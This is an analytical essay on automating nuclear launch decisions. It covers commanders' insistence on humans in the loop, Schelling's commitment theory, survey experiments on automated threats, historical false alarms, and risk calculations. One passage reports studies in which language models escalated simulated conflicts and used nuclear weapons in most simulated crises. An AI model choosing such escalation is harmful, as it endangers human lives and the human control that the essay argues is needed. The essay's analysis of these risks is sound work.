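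So the gain has to be weighed against the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose that in such a crisis the chance of a deliberate attack is 5 percent, and that switching to automatic reduces it to 4 percent. With the shared fault from the earlier example, each suspicious event carries a 0.1 percent risk of a mistaken launch, so about ten such events would cancel the benefit if a nuclear war by mistake would be as bad as a deliberate one. Where submarines already deter the enemy, the benefit is close to zero, and a single suspicious event could outweigh it. Other assumptions would give other results, but an advocate of the automatic mode has to say what the two risks are, and Lowther and McGiffin do not.

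### What American commanders want

The officers who run the American nuclear forces want AI in the command system but reject an automated response. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

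The previous autumn, in remarks that appear in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton had explained that if a president asked for a new option, he would like to provide it in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He wanted AI to process intelligence and keep track of his forces, and promised that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

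At a symposium in 2025, other generals took the same position. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning for the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for an order when an enemy might have compromised some communication links. He insisted on a human in the loop because AI's output depends on the quality of its data, and if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the output was right. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

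Correll, Cotton's successor, took much the same position. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying in 2026 that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for tasks including sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He wanted to integrate AI in a way that "preserves human judgment" and reduces the risk of miscalculation.

Many scholars of AI and nuclear weapons also see some use for the technology. Cox and Williams argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) names better early warning and a more resilient second strike as possible benefits, and warns that improper use could be "world-ending". Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists dangers discussed in a growing literature,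 including machine miscalculation, accidents, and the loss of the pauses in which people could stop an escalation.

The commanders' rule excludes the automatic mode but would permit almost everything in the manual one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a chain in which software does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the president a confident recommendation. The president would be the human in the loop, but he would know only what the software had told him about the attack. Neuman says the human's job is to make sure that the transmitted data are "exactly right", which assumes that someone can check the data against another source. If an attack left the president six minutes, he would need immediate access to that source and to someone who understood it.

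## Automated launch as a way to make threats believable

Even a leader with hours to decide and plenty of weapons that would survive an attack could have a reason to automate nuclear launch. Some nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. If Russia invaded a small NATO country and threatened to use nuclear weapons against anyone who came to its aid, NATO governments might expect Vladimir Putin to reconsider when the moment came, because they could retaliate. Automating the launch would remove his chance to reconsider. Political scientists use the term "tying hands" for making a threat believable by removing one's own ability to back out.

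A state may build a dead hand to remove doubts about its ability to retaliate after a first strike. It may also give up the option of backing down, to convince others that it is willing to carry out a threat. An aggressor can do the latter as easily as a victim.

### Chicken, and the threat that leaves something to chance

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather lose than crash, so a driver who is sure the other cannot swerve will swerve. A driver can therefore win by letting the other see him throw his steering wheel out of the window.

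In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described how a side can make a threat believable by giving up its option to back down. His example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy must decide whether to attack soldiers who have no choice but to fight. Schelling wrote that it would likewise not be crazy for a government to bind itself to carry out a nuclear threat, if the enemy understood the consequences and could control its own actions. But he thought it would be "hard to make it believed", because the Soviet Union would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance".

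Leaders have also tried to make nuclear threats believable with words. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically" together. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere would require a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. In both cases a person would still have had to give the order.

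*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) offers a different solution. A government that cannot credibly threaten certain war can still threaten to create a risk of war. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. Whether the threat is carried out is partly outside the threatener's control, because an accident, a false alarm or somebody's panic might decide it. Someone in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not be believed, but he will make an impression if he starts rocking the boat.

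Schelling imagined an ideal device for making a threat believable, a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day until the enemy complies, and each spin has a known probability of setting off total war. The owner has to show the enemy that he cannot stop it. Schelling remarked that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to hold out in the hope that the owner will lose his nerve.

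The probability that the box goes off has to be small, because the risk builds up while the enemy decides whether to give in. A box that was certain to go off on the first day would leave no time for that decision. If the risk is 1 percent a week, the chance of war within n weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4 percent after four weeks and 41 percent after a year.

A machine that fires whenever an enemy crosses a red line is a much harsher threat. If it works perfectly, it carries no risk until the enemy crosses the line, and then war is certain. Schelling explained that a threatener might prefer a smaller risk because he may have misjudged the enemy's determination, or because the enemy may be unable to stop its own troops in time. If the risk of all-out war is one in twenty, the threatener still has "nineteen-to-one odds" of escaping his mistake, but he has no chance of escaping it if a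 machine is sure to fire.

### The argument for using a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to automated launch. They consider such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they ask whether a government could gain from one.

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way in anything other than self-defence. Sceptics such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that aggressive nuclear threats are not believable. They point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, which India did not. Others follow Schelling and think that a state willing to raise the risk of war can make even an aggressive threat work.

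In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible: bind oneself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. Leaders can already do most of this without a machine. A leader who threatens publicly puts up his reputation as a forfeit, and one who cultivates an image as a madman seems irrational. Officers with predelegated authority may be less afraid of the consequences than their leader. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, in all these cases a person still has to choose to fire, and the target can hope that person won't.

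Automated launch comes closer to an irrevocable commitment, because a computer takes no account of concerns about retaliation unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that people would still have to switch the system on, and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

### Estonia, 2030

No government is known to have used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats in three survey experiments. They registered their predictions beforehand. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Putin, invades Estonia in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Putin threatens to "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

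The scenario then continued in one of two ways:

- In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to the Russian military.
- In the automated version, Putin also announces that the response will be "completely automated". Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, so that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". The intelligence agencies confirm the order and add that the system "has been turned on".

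The system in this scenario would not be retaliating against a nuclear attack. It would start a nuclear war in response to conventional weapons.

Study 1, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read each version. Study 2, in February 2024, used about 1,060 more. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override, and this made the two versions more alike and the test harder. Study 3, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

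| | Study 1 (public) | Study 2 (public) | Study 3 (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without; not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Significantly greater | Slightly greater; not significant | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower; significant |
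| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without; not significant |

In Study 1, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Depending on the version, 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

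The researchers had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, and to increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. In Study 1 it had no significant effect on any of these. Respondents who had just read about a nuclear threat were already alarmed, so automation could do little to alarm them further. If the result is right, a government that has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat would provoke little extra foreign hostility by automating it.

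### How much the experiments show

Schwartz and Horowitz's two main predictions were that automation would make the threat more believable and make people more willing to back down. Each prediction held in two of the three studies, but only Study 1, which used the most strongly worded version of the automated threat, supported both.

The result for the MPs is the most striking, because they are closest to the people who would have to decide, but it is fragile. Nine points in a group of 117 is ten or eleven people. If automation had no effect, the chance of seeing a difference this large would be about 2 percent. That is a fairly low probability, but the MPs' average answer moved by only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. MPs who read both versions could also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found such guesses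 have little effect on answers.

Oddly, the MPs became less willing to cross the line even though they thought Russia was no more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have felt that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

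The answers about accidents raise a further difficulty. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the target safer:

extra risk from crossing the line = p − a

where p is the chance of a nuclear attack if the target crosses the line, and a is the chance of a mistaken attack if it does not. In Study 1, automation raised the public's estimate of p by 12.3 points and its estimate of a by slightly more. Crossing the line therefore seemed no more dangerous, compared with holding back, than it had when Putin was in charge. For the MPs the difference between the two risks was about 12 points without automation and 11 with it.

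Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage the target of a threat to give in. That would be true of Schelling's black box, which stops when the enemy complies. But the Russian system in the scenario would presumably stay on even if NATO held back, and could still fire by mistake. People who backed down because of automation must have been responding to something other than a simple comparison of risks, perhaps dread of the machine. Such dread could still affect a real crisis, but it is not quite the mechanism the theory describes.

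The experiments cannot fully separate the effect of losing human control from the effect of the impression Putin gives by switching on the machine. A leader who would hand nuclear weapons to a computer might seem more reckless, and so more likely to use them in any case. The threat was also milder than the suicidal threats the theory is meant to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one nuclear weapon" because a threat of massive attack might not have been believable.

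About two thirds of the total effect came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which a leader could do without automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that every respondent first read a vaguer scenario in which Putin warned NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. When MPs moved from this to an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control, their willingness to cross the line fell by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Automation lowered it by another 0.18.

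### Proving that the machine is real

The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system existed, but a real government would have to convince its enemies that its system was real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call verification extremely challenging. No state would willingly share the source code of its launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automated threats work, a state has a strong reason to pretend that it has automated its weapons, to get the benefit without the danger.

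A target that is unsure about the machine might estimate the chance of attack as

q × m + (1 − q) × h

where q is the probability that the machine is real and switched on, m is the chance that such a machine would fire, and h is the chance that the leader would fire without one. Suppose that h is 50 percent and m is 90 percent. If the target fully believes in the machine, automation adds 40 points to its estimate. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the machine is real, automation adds only four. Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a threat can have some effect without complete belief, but the effect shrinks along with the belief.

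A state could stage a test in which a computer launches an unarmed missile. This would show that the state could automate a launch, but not that it had automated its nuclear forces or would leave the system on during a crisis. Public statements put a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might support them. Schwartz and Horowitz also think that an autocrat who distrusts his officers, or a leader who is losing a war, would be more believable than most. However, these are signs that a leader might want such a system, and many of them would also appear if a leader wanted others to believe in one without having one.

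A secret override is even harder to rule out. Any sensible leader would want one in case of a false alarm, or if an enemy pilot crossed the line by mistake. If the enemy doesn't know about the override, the leader loses nothing by having it. The enemy should therefore suspect that every automated system has one, and will again have to judge whether the leader would really let nuclear war begin.

With automation, the leader would still have to act, but to stop the launch instead of to start it. If the missiles left within seconds of detection, he might have no chance to stop them. Even if he had time, he might not use the override. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

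Even if a threatener persuaded everyone that he had no override, the threat would still have to meet Schelling's other condition, that the enemy must be able to control its own actions. The red line in the Estonian scenario applies to all of NATO's more than thirty members, so Britain could back down and still suffer a nuclear attack because another ally had sent its aircraft.

### What Schwartz and Horowitz recommend

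In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they measured "meaningful but modest" and say that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch. They still want governments to prepare for an adversary that does, or claims to have done so. They say NATO members should use wargames to work out how to respond to an automated threat, but should not build automated launch systems themselves because the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation are too great.

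They also suggest that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would weaken the defensive motive for automation. This would do little to reduce the coercive motive, since a country with a perfectly secure arsenal could still want its threats to be more believable.

Another proposal is for nuclear-armed states to sign a legally binding agreement not to automate launch, and for each to write the ban into its domestic law. Schwartz and Horowitz admit that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think a formal promise would make the consequences of cheating more serious. A state that cannot prove it has given up automated launch would also struggle to prove it has adopted it, so the difficulty of verification would at least hamper threats based on automation too.

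Finally, they propose that governments announce that they will impose costs, such as economic sanctions, on any state that their intelligence agencies catch building an automated launch system. This might discourage a state from starting. But to justify the sanctions, the governments would probably have to confirm publicly that the system was real. In the experiments, British and American intelligence vouched for Putin's system, and an aggressor who could not prove his own claim might welcome such confirmation.

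## How a false alarm would pass through an automated system

A leader who switches on an automated launcher must accept the consequences of whatever the warning system reports next. Since 1960, American and Soviet warning systems have falsely reported several nuclear attacks, and each time someone found the mistake before anyone launched a missile. The surviving records are detailed enough to estimate what would have happened under pre-selected responses (level 3), automated launch after nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders (level 4), and automated launch on warning alone (level 5).

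### Six false alarms

In October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack. It had picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon and a thirtieth of a second from a missile 5,000 km away. But a radar that sends out repeated pulses can match a late echo to the wrong pulse, which is probably why the moon looked like a missile. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, writes in *Salvific User Error* (Survival, 2026) that the warning carried a stated probability of 99.9 percent. In his account, which the Russian-language news outlet RTVI quotes, the radar station found the cause before NORAD informed the president. The United States had no warning satellites in service yet, so it could not check the radar's report with a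 second kind of sensor.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, a set of lecture slides (Hayes, 2018), summarises the case from the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents. The operators made the report after a satellite happened to appear on the screen while a test program was simulating a launch from Cuba. Nobody had told them to expect a satellite, and other radars that could have checked the report were not working. The doubt ended only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

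The radar report that alarmed Odom on 3 October 1979 also began with a real object. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate that it was an old rocket body in a low orbit, about to fall back to Earth. The radar had tracked it, and the computer had calculated a launch point and an impact point for it.

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern that matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. A simulated attack for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got onto the live display. The usual explanation, that a training tape was in the wrong computer, is too simple, and NORAD could never reproduce the error.

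In a report forwarded by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Harold Brown wrote that staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The staff judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown also assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman crews received a preliminary launch warning.

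On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, then none, then a wave of land-based missiles. NORAD's computers continually sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles, and a faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that revealed the error within minutes: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Bomber crews had already started their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the crews had to start their engines again.

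According to Robert Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that a reported attack by 2,200 missiles was false. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because that night's alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits a call at three, and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros.

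The best-known Soviet false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a warning centre. His screens showed five American Minuteman missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov did not report an attack. He knew the system was new and relatively untested, and he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

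| Alarm | What ended it | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5, using the same report | Level 5, if satellites and radars must both detect the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar staff recognised the moon | Probably stopped | Stopped | Launch | Not yet possible |
| October 1962 | No explosion followed | Stopped only if the person waited | Stopped | Launch | Not yet possible |
| 3 October 1979 | No second radar confirmed the track | Probably stopped | Stopped | Launch, unless the rules ignored single missiles | Stopped |
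| 9 November 1979 | Sensors had detected nothing | Probably stopped | Stopped | Launch | Stopped |
| June 1980 | Sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Probably stopped | Stopped | Uncertain | Stopped |
| September 1983 | Petrov distrusted the report | Depends on the person | Stopped | Launch | Stopped |

*The entries for levels 3 to 5 are estimates. Level 3 assumes that the person has time to check.*

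A level 4 machine would not have responded to any of the six alarms because no nuclear weapon had exploded. A level 5 machine's response would have depended on where it got its data. One that read satellite and radar data directly, instead of NORAD's processed output, would have rejected the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 before any bomber crew started its engines.

In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff imposed a similar rule on people. They ordered that no forces should move in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history held by the National Security Archive. Computers could therefore improve nuclear safety by checking warnings, without being given the power to launch.

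### What Petrov prevented

The evidence does not support Orlando's claim that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. It also does not support the stronger claim, made in many popular accounts, that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

Petrov's job was to report warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. Other officers and then the political leadership would have had to accept his report, and Soviet ground radars would have found no missiles to track. How the leaders would have responded is also unclear. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented, with no definitive information on the role of launch on warning. Soviet planners had also considered riding out an attack. Launch on warning was becoming more realistic for them by the early 1980s, so the danger was real, but nobody can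 say how close the alarm would have come to causing a launch.

Petrov kept a false report from reaching frightened leaders at a tense time. A level 5 machine acting on satellite data alone would have replaced both Petrov and everyone above him who might have caught the mistake.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

A warning system that detects nearly every attack can still be wrong almost every time it reports one, because real attacks are so rare. The chance that an alarm is real is

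d × a ÷ (d × a + f × (1 − a))

where a is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the system detects it, and f is the daily chance of a convincing false alarm.

Suppose the system detects 99 percent of attacks and produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, so the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 1 in 3,650, or 0.000274. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.000274), or about 0.4 percent, so a leader who dismissed it would be right more than 99 times in 100.

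If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same sensors has a probability of 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.000274), or about 78 percent, of being real. Most people would believe such an alarm, but more than one in five would be false.

A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis. In peacetime, an attack is so unlikely that staff who receive an alarm look for a fault first. In a crisis, they have good reason to take the alarm seriously, so a false one is more likely to get through. A crisis is also when Lowther and McGiffin imagine a president switching the system to automatic.

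False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. The New Jersey radar in 1962 was part of an emergency warning network that the military had just set up. Hart and Goldwater's figures suggest that even the estimate of one convincing false alarm in ten years may be too optimistic. From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which brings in the president. One of the four was a Soviet training exercise with real missiles. If all four count as convincing, a crisis alarm would be real only about 12 percent of the time, instead of 78 percent.

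Warning staff already consider how likely an attack was before the alarm. In June 1978 a radar system's computer wrongly reported a threat. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and others should have detected an attack earlier. Engineers could write this check into a program, but they would also have to give it an estimate of the chance of an attack that day. If they entered one in a thousand when the true chance was one in a hundred thousand, the program would calculate a 78 percent chance that an alarm was real, instead of about 3.5 percent.

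### Waiting for explosions

The moon, a falling rocket body or sunlight on clouds can trigger a false attack warning from a radar or an infrared satellite, but none of them produces the flash, shock wave and ground tremor of a nuclear explosion at several sites at once. An automated system that launches only if it detects these effects and loses contact with the leadership would not be triggered by most of the errors that have occurred so far. In the 1962 case, the absence of an explosion finally showed that the alarm was false.

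In exchange, a state with a level 4 system gives up launching before impact. Its silo missiles and command posts may be destroyed before the system acts, so level 4 does not help a government that wants to launch its silo missiles before it loses them. It helps only a government that fears losing its leaders or communications and has some weapons that would survive. A state that automates because its decision time is too short therefore needs level 5, the level most exposed to false alarms.

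Some errors remain possible at level 4. In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar in Greenland. None of the weapons produced a nuclear explosion, but such an explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of an attack. A launcher that required several explosions and a break in contact with the leadership would still not have fired. Those conditions protect much less well once a war has begun. Ashton Carter, later the American defense secretary, warned in 1987 that a real nuclear explosion could make it harder to tell a limited attack from an all-out one, because damaged sensors would give inconsistent readings. After a few nuclear explosions on military bases, a level 4 machine that had lost its link to the leaders might trigger massive retaliation while they were still alive and trying to negotiate.

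### Unfamiliar events and doctored data

Software would have no real attack to train on, and past false alarms would be a poor substitute because each of the six had a different immediate cause. After the 1960 alarm, engineers could have trained software to recognise the moon, but this would not have prepared it for a test program that coincided with a satellite, and neither case would have prepared it for a faulty chip.

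Orlando argues more broadly that a slight departure from standard procedure can paralyse or deceive an AI system. He cites CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, and ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its own reasoning. These examples are weak because software now solves many CAPTCHAs and that version of ChatGPT dates from 2023. The lack of data is a better argument because it would also apply to a much more capable system.

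He also cites an experiment in which most language models escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a newer study from King's College London, in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. These findings are good reasons not to let a chatbot choose a nuclear strategy, but they provide little evidence about whether a launcher would recognise a false alarm, since the models were making decisions in a story, not interpreting sensor data.

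An enemy could also create the unfamiliar event deliberately. Hart and Goldwater praised the staff who rejected the bad data in June 1980, but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An attacker might send obviously false data first, hoping that people, or a program's consistency checks, would then dismiss the signs of the real attack. Deception can also raise the estimate of background risk. In November 1962 the Americans received an urgent warning of an imminent Soviet attack through Oleg Penkovsky, their best-placed spy in Moscow, whom the KGB had already arrested. A program that raised its estimate of the danger whenever such a warning arrived would have been more likely to accept the next false alarm.

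With a level 4 launcher, a third party might try to start a war between two others by detonating a stolen weapon and cutting communications. This would be very hard to do, but it would work even if every sensor reading were accurate.

The faulty chip of 1980 also suggests what a hacker could do. It was in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages after the sensor data had been checked, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. An intruder who controlled that equipment could have faked an attack warning without tampering with a satellite or radar. NORAD later installed such a display and added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from each message that lets the receiver detect accidental changes. This catches errors from a faulty chip, but an intruder who can rewrite the message may be able to recalculate the number too. To stop the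 intruder, messages must carry secret codes that he does not have. An automated launcher would then have to reject every message without those codes, including real warnings from stations too damaged to supply them.

### People as the last check

At level 3, and at lower levels where software prepares the assessment, a person can still stop a false alarm, but only if they are willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such doubt less likely. In 2003, for example, a missile defence crew let its system shoot down a British aircraft. Saltini and Pan (2024) also warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators who distrust a system may hesitate when it is right.

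Horowitz (2026) thinks that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This is plausible for software whose mistakes people see often, but the operators of a nuclear warning system might rarely see one. Petrov doubted his equipment partly because it was new. An officer whose equipment had made no visible mistake in twenty years would have less reason to doubt it, and would never have practised rejecting a false alarm. The American staff of 1979 and 1980 had plenty of practice because they evaluated a possible threat about every four days. Software that filtered out all but the most convincing alarms would save staff work, but it would also leave them unprepared to recognise a convincing alarm as false.

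Orlando argues that human "errors" have saved the world. He thinks people's doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable, and that officers who departed from their instructions prevented disasters. That describes Petrov, whose superiors reprimanded him, and to some extent the duty officer in October 1979, who did not make the emergency call that the rules required. But the officers who ended the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 did so largely by comparing the display with the sensors, which was their job. A machine could follow that procedure, but it could not so easily reproduce Petrov's reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, unless a designer had thought of it beforehand.

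Advocates of automation can point out that people make mistakes too. In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. In August 2007, crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. The warheads went without their required protection for 36 hours. Hayes lists six separate errors, several by people who should have checked the weapons but did not. Layers of human checking can share a fault, such as a lax working culture, just as several algorithms can share faulty data.

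The record of false alarms is also too short to prove that people reliably catch them. If people missed a quarter of such alarms, they would still have an 18 percent chance of catching six in a row. Brown told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", but no one could have known that. Sagan thinks the same alarms might have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

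In these alarms, however, the human errors came at stages where people could still correct them. The bomber crews switched off their engines and the fighters landed. A mistaken launch would have required further errors by senior officers and the president. An automated launcher would remove those later checks, so a similar error could destroy several cities. To be equally safe, the machine alone would have to be as reliable as the whole chain of people.

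### The break-even test

If a mistaken nuclear war would do as much harm as a deliberate one, automation pays only if

cut in the yearly chance of a deliberate attack > rise in the yearly chance of a mistaken launch

If people would sometimes launch by mistake too, only the amount that the machine adds to that risk counts on the right-hand side.

With the peacetime figures, a daily chance of attack of one in a million comes to about 0.037 percent a year, and one convincing false alarm every ten years is a 10 percent chance each year. If the launcher is always on and rejects 99 percent of those alarms, and people would have rejected them all, it adds 0.1 percent a year to the risk of war. That is nearly three times the whole risk of a deliberate attack, so automation would fail the test even if it deterred every attacker. To pass, it would have to reject more than 99.6 percent of convincing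 false alarms, or more than 99.8 percent if it deterred only half of the attacks.

The result changes if a leader switches the launcher on only during a crisis. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each day, it is about 1.4 percent over two weeks, while the chance of a convincing false alarm at the original rate is about 0.4 percent. A launcher that rejected no false alarms would break even by reducing the chance of an attack by a little more than a quarter. Of these calculations, this one most favors automation. But at the alarm rate of 1979 and 1980, the chance of a false alarm in those two weeks would be about 10 percent, and the launcher would have to reject at least 86 percent of false alarms to break even, even if it deterred every attack. The case for switching it on therefore depends heavily on how often a crisis produces convincing false alarms, which nobody knows.

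Borrowing from the regulation of nuclear power stations, Saltini and Pan instead suggest an absolute limit: states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year, whether or not a person is in the loop. Engineers would estimate how often an event such as false threat data occurs, then multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. With one convincing false alarm every ten years and three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. A fault common to all three safeguards could make the risk far higher.

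Saltini and Pan admit that states may be unable to calculate the risk of a mistaken launch with confidence. A state could not establish it from experience either, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below one in ten million would take about 30 million years of operation without a mistaken launch. The state would have to rely on a model of everything that could go wrong, but the false alarms since 1960 came largely from faults that the designers had not foreseen.

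## How one side's automation changes the other side's choices

Two nuclear-armed states could also end up in a war that neither wants, even if every sensor and program works as designed. Schelling explained how with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, in his chapter on "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may expect the man to shoot, and shoot first to save himself, and the man may shoot because he expects the burglar to reason that way.

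Schelling pointed out that if shooting first would make neither man safer, neither has a reason to shoot or to fear that the other will. But even a small advantage in shooting first can grow into a reason to shoot, because each man's temptation adds to the other's fear.

Call the two states A and B. In a crisis, a frightened government in B does better to wait as long as

w × H < r × D

where w is the chance that A will attack if B waits, H is the damage B would suffer if A struck first, r is the chance that A would retaliate if B struck first, and D is the damage from that retaliation. Suppose H is 100, D is 80 (because B's strike would destroy some of A's weapons) and r is 50 percent. Striking first would cost B 40, so B should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 40 percent. This leaves out anything B might hope to gain by attacking.

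### B's response to A's launcher

Now A switches on an automated launcher, and B believes that A has done so. If the launcher raises r from 50 to 90 percent, B would lose 72 by striking first, and should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 72 percent. A would then have less reason to fear B and to strike first itself. Automation is stabilising here if B cannot stop the launcher and trusts it to fire only after a real attack.

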